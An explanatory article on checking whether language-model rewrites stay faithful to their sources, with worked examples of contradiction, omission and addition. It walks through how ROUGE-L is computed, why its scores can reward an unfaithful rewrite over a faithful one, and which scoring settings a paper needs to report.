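# Measuring whether language-model rewrites stay faithful: ROUGE and human rubrics

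## What a faithful rewrite must keep and how rewrites fail

A large language model, a program that learns to write from huge amounts of text, can turn a document (the source) into another version (the rewrite), such as an outline, a plainer text for lay readers, or the same facts in a different order. A rewrite is faithful to the extent that it agrees with the source. A reader who has only the rewrite cannot check this, so someone has to compare the two texts. Researchers mostly do this in one of two ways. They compute a score from the words that the texts share, often one from a family called ROUGE, or they ask people to grade the rewrite by a rubric, a set of written instructions on what to score and what each score means.

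What counts as a fault depends on the task. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which describes a test suite for Russian-speaking models, defines summarising as keeping the essential information and omitting the rest. A missing detail is therefore a fault only if it mattered, which someone has to judge. Open generation has no source to compare against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), Liu, Gangal and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Haruki Murakami" when a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The winner was Jon Fosse, and a grader can catch the error only by checking the answer against facts about the world.

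Restructuring means reorganising a text, for example into headed points, with the aim of keeping all its content. Simplification has much the same aim. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025), on biomedical texts, describes it as using plainer vocabulary and simpler sentences while keeping the meaning strictly equivalent. In both tasks, losing a detail is a fault even if no reader would have missed it.

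### The StruXGPT task

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM's Cognition via Structurization*, wanted to help language models answer questions about long texts by reorganising the text before the answering model reads it. The reorganised passage has three layers. The top layer is the scope, a short noun phrase that names the topic. The second layer consists of several aspects, each also a noun or noun phrase. Under each aspect is a numbered list of descriptions, which are full sentences that give the detail. In one example from the paper, a list of measures against disease in rice seedlings, the scope names the prevention measures, "Seed disinfection" is one of the aspects, and the instruction to soak the seeds in 8 kg of water for 60 hours is a description under it.

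A rewrite may condense the scope and the aspects but not the descriptions. In their prompt, the written instruction given to the model, Liu, Fu and colleagues require each description to be faithful to the original and add that "you should NOT remove any descriptive segment in this layer" (capitals in the original). They gave this prompt to Qwen-Max, a large commercial model, and used about 22,500 of its outputs to train a much smaller model, StruXGPT, for the same job. A later paper, *ToM* (2025), presents a method for reasoning over long documents. Its prompt also calls for keeping all the original content, with numbered headings up to four levels deep.

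A comparison by Liu, Fu and colleagues gives one reason for a rewrite to keep everything. They had LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, answer questions on five sets of documents. Its average score was 24.5 with the original texts, 27.0 with the restructured texts, and 21.2 with summaries of each paragraph that were at most three sentences long. Summaries written with the question in view scored 24.7, about level with the originals. They explain the lower score by saying that the summaries lost critical information. The model is old and the scores are low, but this explanation does not depend on the model, because anyone who summarises without knowing what readers will ask has to guess what to keep.

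Even when told to keep everything, a model may add, drop or change content. The paper prints several models' outputs for a short passage about Facebook's stock. Qwen-7B, a small model not trained for this task, added a long "Note" explaining its choices. LLaMA2-7B dropped the statement that Facebook sells nothing tangible. The passage also includes a warning that prices "can go down as fast as they went up", which one of the two trained StruXGPT models changed to "gains can be just as quick as they were achieved". The new wording is barely grammatical and, if it means anything, describes rises rather than falls. Liu, Fu and colleagues present that output as a success. They may have missed the garbled line because the output has all three layers in place.

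### One source, four rewrites

A short invented example makes the failures easier to tell apart. The source reads:

> The clinic tested 40 patients in March. Two patients reported headaches. The drug was not approved for children.

| Rewrite | Text | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | Drug approval: children are excluded. Complaints: headaches in two participants. Testing: 40 people, by the clinic, in March. | None |
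| B | The clinic tested 40 patients in March. Two patients reported headaches. The drug was approved for children. | Contradiction |
| C | The clinic tested 40 patients in March. The drug was not approved for children. | Omission |
| D | The clinic tested 40 patients in March. Two patients reported headaches. The drug was not approved for children. Parents should consult a doctor before use. | Addition |

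Rewrite A reverses the order, replaces many of the words and breaks the sentences into headed points, but it loses none of the content. It changes "patients" to "participants" in one place and "people" in another, and "not approved" to "excluded". A strict reader could object to these changes, but most would accept them.

Rewrite B drops only the word "not" from the source, so a parent who reads it learns the opposite of the truth. This error is a contradiction, a statement that conflicts with the source. It is not an omission, even though a word is missing, because the useful unit here is the claim, a single statement that a reader can check on its own. Rewrite B still contains a claim about children and the drug, but that claim is wrong.

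Rewrite C omits the claim that two patients had headaches. Every remaining statement agrees with the source, so a reader without the source can't tell that anything is missing. Omission lowers completeness, the degree to which the rewrite keeps the source's content.

Rewrite D keeps everything and then gives advice. The advice is sensible. The source neither gives nor implies it, which makes it an addition.

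Additions and contradictions together make up hallucination, which is content in the rewrite that the source does not support. An older pair of terms makes nearly the same distinction. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document. It calls the hallucination intrinsic when the summary misrepresents material from the document and extrinsic when it adds material from elsewhere. The hallucination in Rewrite B is intrinsic, and the one in Rewrite D is extrinsic.

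Neither term covers omission, and an evaluation can leave it out altogether. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the prompt of a "faithfulness" judge, a language model used in production to check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. The prompt tells the judge not to flag anything that came up in the consultation but is missing from the note, since such gaps do not count as errors. Rewrite C passes under that rule, even though it omits the headaches. A definition of faithfulness that considers only what the rewrite contains is coherent, and may even be right for a summary, but an evaluation of restructuring must also check completeness.

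### Faithful to a false source

Faithfulness is separate from factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world. Suppose the clinic really tested 60 patients and whoever wrote the source typed 40 by mistake. Rewrite A repeats the 40, so it is still faithful even though the number is wrong. A rewrite with 60 would be correct but would contradict the source. A judge of faithfulness has to mark that contradiction, even though a user might well want the mistake fixed, because readers can't tell a model's silent corrections from its errors.

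Researchers create this conflict on purpose. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, tested ways of holding a model to the text in front of it, partly on NQ-Swap, a question set whose passages conflict with what models learned in training. With Llama2-13B, another older open model, accuracy ranged from 1.5% under the worst of the six methods to 74% under the best. Such a test can reveal when a model ignores the source and writes from memory, which can look perfectly faithful if the source is true and well known.

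The same separation applies to additions. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) has a category of "factual hallucinations", which are correct but absent from the source, and suggests that they could improve summaries. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) likewise notes that extrinsic hallucinations can often be accurate. Even if a line of background improves a news summary, it is still a fault in a restructured document, because the reader will assume it came from the source.

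Not everyone uses the words this way. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from papers published between 2019 and 2024. Most checked the output against its input. Seven papers checked it against outside knowledge, 11 left unclear what they had checked it against, and five gave no definition. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, applies the label "faithfulness hallucination" to an answer that misreads the question, not to one that departs from a source text. In their rubric, Liu, Fu and colleagues use "factuality" to mean whether the three-layer structure is right.

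Liu, Gangal and colleagues try to unify the competing definitions of hallucination. In their opening example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address in Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on open question answering might not, because it is true. They propose that evaluators always state the reference against which they judge claims, the part of that reference the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A text then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference.

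This resolves the Holmes case but helps less with Rewrite D. Their scheme also allows a claim to be "unknown", and unknown claims do not count as hallucinations. The source doesn't cover what parents should do, so the added advice would probably be labelled unknown and Rewrite D would pass. The older 2020 definition is a better fit for restructuring. It depends only on whether the source supports the text, so Rewrite D would fail.

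### How real rewrites fail

Real rewrites fail in the same ways as the invented ones, often in otherwise careful text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists patterns from rewrites of scientific prose. One rewrite dropped the name of a laboratory method, another described a titration procedure that the original never mentions, and a third narrowed a finding about Eurasians to "Europeans and East Asians". The list also includes harmless changes that a judge has to accept, such as writing out "pi to pi*" where the original used symbols.

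One rewritten sentence can contain several failures. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. Asked to correct only the grammar, a Claude Haiku model wrote "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It also dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently. Dropping "perhaps" changes the meaning because, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues point out, "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims.

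The measured rate of unfaithful rewrites depends heavily on what the auditor looks for. In *CHASE* (2026), a study of what happens to online content when ranking is the only target, Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited rewrites by a GPT model and passed 93.0% of them. It found fabricated content in 3.4%, missing citations in 2.3% and missing quotations in 2.1%. It checked only for these faults, so a rewrite that lost an ordinary sentence, as Rewrite C did, could pass, and the true share of faithful rewrites may be lower.

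Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured loss without an auditor. They told a model to transform a document, for instance to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then to undo the change, and they compared the result with the original. For the three strongest of their 19 models, all from early 2026, one such round trip lowered the score by between 3% and 6%, and ten in a row lowered it by about a quarter. In a closer analysis of GPT 5.2, tasks that reorganised the whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local edits.

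Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but got it wrong. Deletions are easier to find, because counting a recipe's ingredients before and after the rewrite will reveal a missing one, but not a change from 200 g of butter to 800 g. If the pattern across models holds for later ones, judges will see fewer rewrites like C and more like B.

### Comparing words and asking people

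Evaluators can check hundreds of rewrites for these failures by comparing words or by asking people. Comparing words is cheaper. ROUGE-L, the relevant ROUGE metric here, gives a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A computer calculates it instantly and gets the same answer every time, but the score doesn't account for what the words mean. Human readers compare the two texts and score the rewrite by a rubric. This takes time and money, and two readers may disagree, but a person can see that "children are excluded" keeps the point and that a missing "not" destroys it. People can also score different failures separately. In the biomedical track that *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reviews, they scored completeness and faithfulness separately, and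 the best system of 2023 beat the average for expert-written adaptations on both. Liu, Fu and colleagues used both methods on the same restructured texts, first ROUGE-L and then 17 trained annotators. More recently, evaluators have also used an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score or label another model's output.

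## Computing ROUGE-L between a source and its rewrite

Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California presented ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in a 2004 paper, *ROUGE: A Package for Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*. At the time, researchers tested their summarisation systems at a yearly evaluation, the Document Understanding Conference, where people read and graded the summaries. Lin's paper cites an estimate that even simple grading on that scale would take more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE was meant to save much of that labour. People write one or more reference summaries of each document, and a program counts the words or phrases that a machine's summary shares with them.

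ROUGE was designed to compare a generated summary with a reference summary, without using the source document. Scoring a rewrite against its source, as Liu, Fu and colleagues did, applies the same formulas to a different task, so the same score has a different meaning.

### Three ways of counting overlap

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words they share. A repeated word or pair counts only as many times as it appears in the text that has fewer copies of it. ROUGE-L uses the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

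Lin's paper justifies ROUGE-L with a small example. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares three single words and one pair ("the gunman") with the reference, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give them the same scores. But the LCS is three words long for the first candidate ("police the gunman") and two for the second ("the gunman"), so ROUGE-L scores the first higher. ROUGE-L gives credit for shared words in the same order, even if they aren't adjacent.

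Each count then gives two ratios. For a reference of m words and a judged text of n words, ROUGE-L has:

recall R = LCS / m

precision P = LCS / n

ROUGE-1 uses the number of shared words in place of the LCS length. ROUGE-2 uses the number of shared pairs of adjacent words, and the text lengths are also counted in pairs, as m − 1 and n − 1.

Either ratio is easy to inflate by itself. A text that contains the whole reference plus a thousand other words has a recall of 1, and a text that consists of one word from the reference has a precision of 1. Lin (2005), in *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package*, explains that earlier versions of the program printed only recall. This was enough because the conference limited the length of summaries, so nobody could gain by writing more. Version 1.5 added precision and a combined F score for tasks without a limit:

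F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (R + β² × P)

The weight β sets the importance of recall relative to precision. With R = 0.9 and P = 0.5, F is 0.64 at β = 1 and 0.78 at β = 2, and it approaches the recall of 0.9 as β grows. Lin's program uses α = 1 / (1 + β²) instead of β. The default α of 0.5 corresponds to β = 1, which weights recall and precision equally and gives the F1 score.

For ROUGE-L, F1 has a simple form. With β = 1 the formula is 2PR / (P + R). The product PR equals LCS² / (mn), and the sum P + R equals LCS × (m + n) / (mn). Dividing one by the other leaves:

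F1 = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

So F1 depends on only three numbers, the two lengths and the LCS.

### Finding the longest common subsequence

A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ subsequences, far too many to compare one by one. Programs fill in a table instead. Let C(i, j) be the length of the LCS of the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other. If i or j is zero, C(i, j) is zero. Every other cell follows from its neighbours:

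- if word i of the first text is the same as word j of the second, C(i, j) = C(i − 1, j − 1) + 1
- if the two words differ, C(i, j) is the larger of C(i − 1, j) and C(i, j − 1)

If the two words match, they extend the longest common series found before them. If they differ, at least one of them isn't the last word of the longest common series, so dropping it doesn't shorten the series. The bottom right cell gives the length for the full texts. Two texts of 1,000 words each need a million cells, which a computer can fill quickly.

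Liu, Fu and colleagues illustrate the weakness of ROUGE-L with the sentences "They adopt ROUGE" and "ROUGE is adopted". The whole table for that pair is small:

| | (no words) | ROUGE | is | adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(no words)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **They** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **adopt** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **ROUGE** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only match is in the bottom row, where both words are "ROUGE", so that cell is 0 + 1 = 1. The two cells to its right take the same value. The LCS is one word and each text has three words, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33. Recall and precision are also 0.33 because the texts have the same length.

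Part of the trouble seems to be that ROUGE counts "adopt" and "adopted" as different words. Stemming, which cuts words down to their roots, makes them match, so the sentences share two words out of three and ROUGE-1 rises from 0.33 to 0.67. ROUGE-L stays at 0.33 because the root "adopt" comes before "ROUGE" in one sentence and after it in the other. A common subsequence can therefore include either word but not both. In the table, the cell where "adopt" meets "adopted" changes from 0 to 1, but the final cell is still 1. ROUGE-2 is zero with or without stemming, since the sentences share no adjacent pair of words.

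### Scoring against the source

Liu, Fu and colleagues use ROUGE-L to test how well a model answers questions, comparing its answers with reference answers much as Lin intended. They also use it to test the restructuring itself, comparing the rewrite with the original text, which serves as the reference. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) also write the formulas with the source as the reference, comparing the reconstructed sentence with the one sent. Their survey, *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, covers systems that transmit the meaning of a message rather than its exact symbols. They consider ROUGE useful for measuring how much of the source's wording survives, but warn that it may underrate a valid paraphrase.

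With the source as the reference, recall is the share of the source's words that the rewrite keeps in order. Precision is the share of the rewrite's words that come from the source in order. Recall is an unreliable measure of completeness, and one minus precision is an unreliable measure of hallucination, because replacing a word with a synonym lowers both ratios. Moving a sentence can also lower both, even if every word in it survives.

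The scores that Liu, Fu and colleagues report for 200 test passages are easier to interpret with this in mind:

| Model that wrote the rewrites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| StruXGPT, trained from Qwen-7B | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| StruXGPT, trained from LLaMA2-7B | 0.61 | 0.66 |

A recall of 0.63 means that, on average, 37% of the source's words were not in the LCS. Qwen-Max may have cut, replaced or moved those words, so the figure doesn't mean that the rewrites lost 37% of the content.

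For a single pair of texts, recall divided by precision equals n / m, the length of the rewrite relative to the source. This is only approximate for averages, but it suggests that the Qwen-Max texts were about 7% shorter than their sources and the LLaMA2-7B texts about 15% shorter. LLaMA2-7B also has the highest precision of the five, which would fit a model that copies closely and leaves things out, as it did when it dropped a statement from the passage about Facebook's stock.

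A rewrite has only one source, so using the source as the reference avoids having to choose among several references. *References Matter* (2025) examines how ROUGE and similar scores change when researchers swap one human-written reference summary for another. The ranking of systems by ROUGE depended strongly on the reference, and the choice of reference often moved scores by more than the differences among the best models. However, ROUGE-L scores computed against the source aren't comparable with those in the summarisation literature, which measure overlap with human-written summaries.

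### The length ceiling

The LCS can't be longer than the shorter of the two texts. This hardly matters when both are summaries of about 100 words, but a source can be many times longer than its rewrite, which lowers the maximum F1. Suppose the source has 5n words and the rewrite has n words, all copied from the source in order. The LCS is then n words long, and F1 is 2n / (5n + n) = 0.33, the highest possible score for a rewrite of that length.

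If the rewrite is r times as long as the source and r is at most 1, recall can't exceed r. Precision can still reach 1, so the highest possible F1 is 2r / (1 + r).

| Rewrite's length relative to the source | Highest recall | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four fifths | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One fifth | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| One tenth | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A rewrite longer than the source also can't reach an F1 of 1, because its extra words lower precision. At twice the source's length, the highest possible F1 is again 0.67.

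An F1 of 0.33 could therefore come from a short extract copied perfectly or from a full-length paraphrase like "ROUGE is adopted". The extract has a recall of 0.20 and a precision of 1.00, while the paraphrase has 0.33 for both, so all three numbers are worth reporting. The ceiling also makes F1 a poor way to rank systems whose outputs differ in length. The Qwen-Max rewrites are roughly 93% of the source's length, which puts their ceiling at about 0.96. Their ratios of 0.63 and 0.68 are well below that, so most of the shortfall must come from changed wording or order.

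### Choices that change the number

The formulas don't specify what counts as a word or which parts of the rewrite to score. Lin wrote the original program in Perl, but many researchers now work in Python. Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation* reproduces some of the original's options in Python. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and evaluation tools, offers a wrapper around Google's code, and the version in Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* is meant to imitate Google's code. Even people who use the same code can get different numbers from the same texts.

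**Tokenisation.** The program first splits each text into words, or tokens. By default, Lightning AI's version replaces every character that isn't a letter or a digit with a space, so "state-of-the-art" becomes four words and "2.5" becomes two. It also removes minus signs, so changing −5 °C to 5 °C in a rewrite doesn't lower the score. Text in a non-Latin alphabet can disappear entirely. In the Hugging Face forum thread *ROUGE score problem*, a user whose ROUGE scores were all zero was told that the tokeniser removes all non-English characters, which meant the scores didn't reflect the quality of the text.

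Lin's program and Lightning AI's both leave stemming off unless the user turns it on. Google's package offers it as an option, using the Porter stemmer, a set of rules that removes plural endings and suffixes such as "-ing" and "-ment" from English words. Stemming usually raises scores because it can make "tested" match "testing", but it did not change ROUGE-L in the example above.

Lin's program can also delete stopwords, common words that supposedly carry little content. Google left this option out, partly because the original list of about 600 words included numbers and the names of days and months. If that list were used, a rewrite could change a listed number, day or month without lowering its ROUGE-L score.

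**List numbers and headings.** A restructured text contains words that the source never had. Liu, Fu and colleagues turn their three layers into ordinary text with a template that opens with "This passage talks about", followed by the scope, and then gives each aspect a number and a heading. An invented example with an 11-word source shows what this can cost:

> Soak the seeds for 60 hours. Drain the field before planting.

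The rewrite follows the template:

> This passage talks about planting: 1. Seeds. Soak the seeds for 60 hours. 2. Field. Drain the field before planting.

It keeps every word of the source in order, so the LCS is 11 and recall is 1. Precision depends on what the evaluator removes before scoring:

| Text scored | Words | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole rewrite | 20 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Without the list numbers | 18 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
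| Without the numbers, headings and opening phrase | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No reader would call this rewrite less faithful because of its headings, but a heading can be wrong, and an evaluator who removes the headings no longer checks them. A sensible compromise is to remove the numbers and the fixed phrase, which the template supplies, keep the headings, which the model wrote, and report this choice. The effect is large here because the source is short, and it would be much smaller in a long document with few headings.

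Google's package contains two versions of ROUGE-L. The first, rougeL, ignores line breaks and computes a single LCS over the two complete texts. The summary-level version, rougeLsum, treats each line as a sentence. For each reference sentence, it finds the LCS with every sentence of the judged text and takes the union of the reference words that matched. It then adds up the sizes of these unions and divides the total by the number of words in the reference to get recall, and by the number in the judged text to get precision.

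Suppose the source is "Nurses weighed the infants on Monday and Friday", which has eight words, and the rewrite puts two sentences on separate lines:

> Nurses weighed the infants on Friday.
>
> Nurses weighed the infants on Monday.

The whole-text LCS is six words, because "Friday" now comes before "Monday" and only one of them can be in the subsequence. Recall is 6/8, precision is 6/12 and F1 is 0.60. At summary level, each line matches six words of the source, with "Friday" among the first line's matches and "Monday" among the second's. Together they cover seven of the source's eight words, all except "and", so recall rises to 7/8, precision to 7/12 and F1 to 0.70.

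When a document has been restructured, much of the reordering does not lower the summary-level score, but that score depends on the line breaks. If neither text has any, it equals the whole-text score. If the source is one unbroken paragraph and the rewrite is a list, each item can match words anywhere in the source, so the order of the items does not affect the score. Google's package has an option to split texts into sentences, which at least splits both texts the same way.

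According to Google, the "ROUGE-L" in *Get To The Point*, a well-known summarisation paper, is the package's rougeLsum. The paper's scores are not directly comparable with rougeL scores, because rougeL is a different measure.

A paper usually reports an average over many documents, and the mean of the F1 scores isn't the same as the F1 calculated from mean recall and mean precision. Suppose one rewrite has a recall of 0.2 and a precision of 1, and another has the two values reversed. Each has an F1 of 0.33, so the mean F1 is 0.33. But mean recall and mean precision are both 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.6. So readers can't work out the mean F1 of the StruXGPT rewrites from the published recall and precision.

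Lin's program averages scores over units of text by default, so each unit counts equally, but it can also pool all the words, which gives long texts more weight. If there are several references, it averages the scores against them by default, while Lightning AI's version takes the best score. Averaging and taking the best score give the same result when the source is the only reference.

### Faulty programs and missing settings

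Version 1.5 of the original ROUGE program had a bug that left the last item out of every average, according to Lin's notes from May 2005. This could change the mean by up to 0.005 with 200 documents and up to 0.1 with ten.

In *Rogue Scores* (2023), Max Grusky reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE. Researchers routinely left out settings and decisions needed to reproduce their scores. Their procedures also differed in ways that changed the scores, so many comparisons between papers were unsound. Thousands of papers relied on non-standard packages with programming errors that produce incorrect scores. Grusky could not say how many published scores are wrong, because researchers seldom cite the software they used, and without that information it is nearly impossible to tell which ones are.

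The section of StruXGPT that reports the ROUGE-L scores gives recall and precision to two decimal places but doesn't specify the package, stemming setting or version of ROUGE-L, or whether the headings counted. The worked example doesn't help to reconstruct the settings, since "They adopt ROUGE" and "ROUGE is adopted" score 0.33 with or without stemming. These omissions don't make the scores wrong, but a reader who repeats the test and gets 0.70 where the paper has 0.63 can't tell whether the rewrites are better or the settings are different.

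### What to state with a score

Anyone who reports a ROUGE-L score for a rewrite should give enough detail for a stranger with the same texts to get the same number:

- the reference, which may be the source or a human-written text
- recall and precision as well as F, with the value of β
- the package and its version, and whether the score is whole-text or summary-level
- the tokeniser, the stemming setting and any stopword list
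- what the evaluator removed before scoring, such as list numbers, headings or formatting marks, and how each text was split into sentences
- the number of documents, the method of averaging, and the typical length of a rewrite relative to its source

A paper could report this in a sentence or two, for instance: "We scored each rewrite against its source with rougeL from rouge-score 0.1.2, using the default tokeniser and no stemming. We removed list numbers but kept headings, and we give mean recall, precision and F1 over 200 passages, along with the median length ratio." If the authors also publish the rewrites, others can rerun the calculation with different settings and see whether the ranking of the systems changes.

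## When the score and the meaning disagree

The source about the clinic has only 18 words, so its four rewrites are easy to score by hand. The scores in the table treat each text as one sequence of words, ignore capitals and punctuation, and use no stemming.

| Rewrite | Failure | Words | LCS | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 18 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| B | Contradiction | 17 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
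| C | Omission | 14 | 14 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| D | Addition | 25 | 18 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Rewrite B is the source without "not". All 17 of its words appear in the source in the same order, so its F1 is 2 × 17 / (18 + 17) = 0.97. Rewrite C lacks the four words about headaches, so its F1 is 28/32 = 0.88. Rewrite D has all 18 words of the source and seven more, so its F1 is 36/43 = 0.84.

Rewrite A is as long as the source, but the longest series of words they share in the same order is "the clinic in March". The other shared words, "drug", "children", "headaches", "two" and "40", can't extend it because they come before "the clinic" in the rewrite and after it in the source. F1 is therefore 8/36, or 0.22.

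The only faithful rewrite gets the lowest score, and the one that tells parents an unapproved drug is approved gets the highest. Among the three faulty rewrites, the score falls as the number of words lost or added rises, from one in B to four in C and seven in D.

### Why rewrite A scores so low

Rewrite A shares nine of its 18 words with the source, so the changes in wording alone reduce its ROUGE-1 score, which ignores order, from 1 to 0.50. Taking order into account lowers the score by another 0.28, because five of the nine shared words are out of sequence.

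Most of that second loss comes from the order of the three lines. If the lines followed the source's order, with testing first and drug approval last, the LCS would grow from four words to seven and ROUGE-L would rise to 0.39. The other two words are out of order within their lines, where "40" now comes before "the clinic" and "headaches" before "two".

Summary-level ROUGE-L, with each sentence on its own line, also gives about 0.39, because the order of the lines doesn't affect it here. Four words match for the first source sentence, one for the second and two for the third. The third could also match the "the" in "the clinic", but scoring programs usually count each word of the rewrite only once. Without that limit, the score would be 0.44.

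Stemming doesn't help. It makes "testing" match "tested" and "approval" match "approved", which raises ROUGE-1 to 0.61. ROUGE-L stays at 0.22 because the longest common subsequence can include either "testing 40" or "the clinic", but not both.

The headings affect the score least. Deleting "Drug approval", "Complaints" and "Testing" would shorten the rewrite to 14 words and raise F1 only to 0.25. It would also damage the text, because "children are excluded" means little without the heading that names the drug.

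### Good edits that lower the score

When a writer replaces words one for one, each replacement in a text of n words lowers ROUGE-L by 1/n. Changing "children" to "minors" in the clinic source lowers the score by 0.06, and so does changing it to "adults", because ROUGE-L doesn't distinguish synonyms from errors.

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) tested harmless rewording on 33 pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Rewording lowered the answers' ROUGE-1 similarity to the correct references from 100 to 88.9. TruthfulQA also includes incorrect references, and the usual test is whether an answer is closer to a correct reference than to an incorrect one. On that test, ROUGE-1 stayed at 97% and summary-level ROUGE-L at 100%, while ROUGE-2 fell from 100% to 93.9%. Comparing the two similarities makes the test less sensitive to rewording, which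 lowers both. Checking a rewrite against its source lacks this protection because there is no incorrect version to compare it with.

How much a paraphrase lowers the score also depends on the metric. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) had a model paraphrase translations while keeping the overall sentence structure. BLEU, a translation metric that counts shared runs of words, fell to slightly less than half its original value, while ROUGE fell much less. Scoring against several references made the metrics fairer to paraphrases, but a rewrite has only one source. An evaluator could write paraphrases of the source as extra references, but would first have to check that they were faithful.

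Changing a sentence from active to passive voice reorders its words and adds new ones. For example, "The clinic tested 40 patients" becomes "40 patients were tested by the clinic". All five original words remain, so ROUGE-1 is 0.83. But the longest common subsequence (LCS) is only two words, either "the clinic" or "40 patients", so ROUGE-L is 0.33.

This may cause trouble when ROUGE-L is used as a filter. *Say It Another Way* (2025) used several automatic rules, including a minimum ROUGE-L score, to decide which model-written paraphrases to accept, then compared the decisions with people's. Changes of voice were among the types of paraphrase where the rules most often rejected what people accepted. Synonym substitution had one of the highest rates of the opposite error. Some rules checked things other than overlap, so ROUGE-L may not have caused every error.

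Merging two sentences can look like an omission. Suppose the source reads "The clinic tested 40 patients. The tests took place in March." and the rewrite reads "The clinic tested 40 patients in March." The rewrite loses no information, but its recall is 7/11, or 0.64. If the model instead splits the single sentence into those two, recall is 1 and precision is 0.64, as if the rewrite had added information. Adding headings lowers precision in the same way.

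### Reordering alone

Restructuring often moves whole sections, which lowers ROUGE-L even if the wording stays the same. Suppose a model copies a text word for word but swaps its two equal halves, which have no words in common. A common subsequence can include words from either half but not both, because the halves are in the opposite order. The longest common subsequence (LCS) is therefore half the text, so recall, precision and F1 are all 0.5.

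The same reasoning works for any number of equal blocks, provided no word appears in more than one block. We number the k blocks in source order and list the numbers in the order of the rewrite. The longest series of numbers in this list that rises from left to right, with gaps allowed, is called the longest increasing subsequence. A common subsequence can include words from two blocks only if the blocks have kept their relative order, so the longest common subsequence keeps as many blocks as there are numbers in the longest increasing subsequence. Dividing that count by k gives the ROUGE-L score.

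If a model puts five sections in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, a longest increasing subsequence is 1, 4, 5, so the score is 3/5. For longer lists, *Asymptotics of the Longest Increasing Subsequence in Random Permutations* (Gupta, 2025) describes a method borrowed from a card game. Taken from left to right, each number goes on the leftmost pile whose top number is larger, or starts a new pile on the right if there is none. The final number of piles is the length of the longest increasing subsequence. In the example, 1 goes on top of 3, 2 goes on top of 4, and 5 starts a third pile.

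The expected score for a random order is the average score over all possible orders. Three blocks have six orders. The original order keeps three blocks in sequence, the exact reverse keeps one, and the other four keep two each, so the average is 12/6 = 2 blocks and the expected score is 2/3, or 0.67. Four blocks have 24 orders, which keep a total of 58 blocks in sequence, so the average is 2.42 blocks and the expected score is 0.60.

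For large k, the expected length approaches 2√k, as Gupta explains in a history of the problem. Stanislaw Ulam raised the question in 1961, and two pairs of mathematicians, Logan and Shepp and Vershik and Kerov, independently found the answer in 1977. Dividing by k gives an expected score of about 2/√k. The approximation is too high for documents of ordinary size. *A Stirling-type formula for the distribution of the length of longest increasing subsequences* (2022) gives a more precise expansion, which begins:

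expected length ≈ 2√k − 1.771 × k^(1/6) + 1/2

For ten blocks, these three terms give an expected score of 0.42, compared with 0.63 from 2/√k. For 100 blocks, they give 0.17, compared with 0.20. So if a document has 100 sentences of equal length, a copy that keeps every sentence word for word but shuffles their order could score lower than rewrite A.

Few rewriters shuffle at random. A model that moves only one section out of ten a long way still scores 0.9, while one that reverses all ten scores 0.1. In the StruXGPT results, the Qwen-Max rewrites had an average recall of 0.63, close to what four shuffled blocks would score with their wording unchanged. Qwen-Max also paraphrased, which lowers recall, so it probably kept the passages mostly in their original order.

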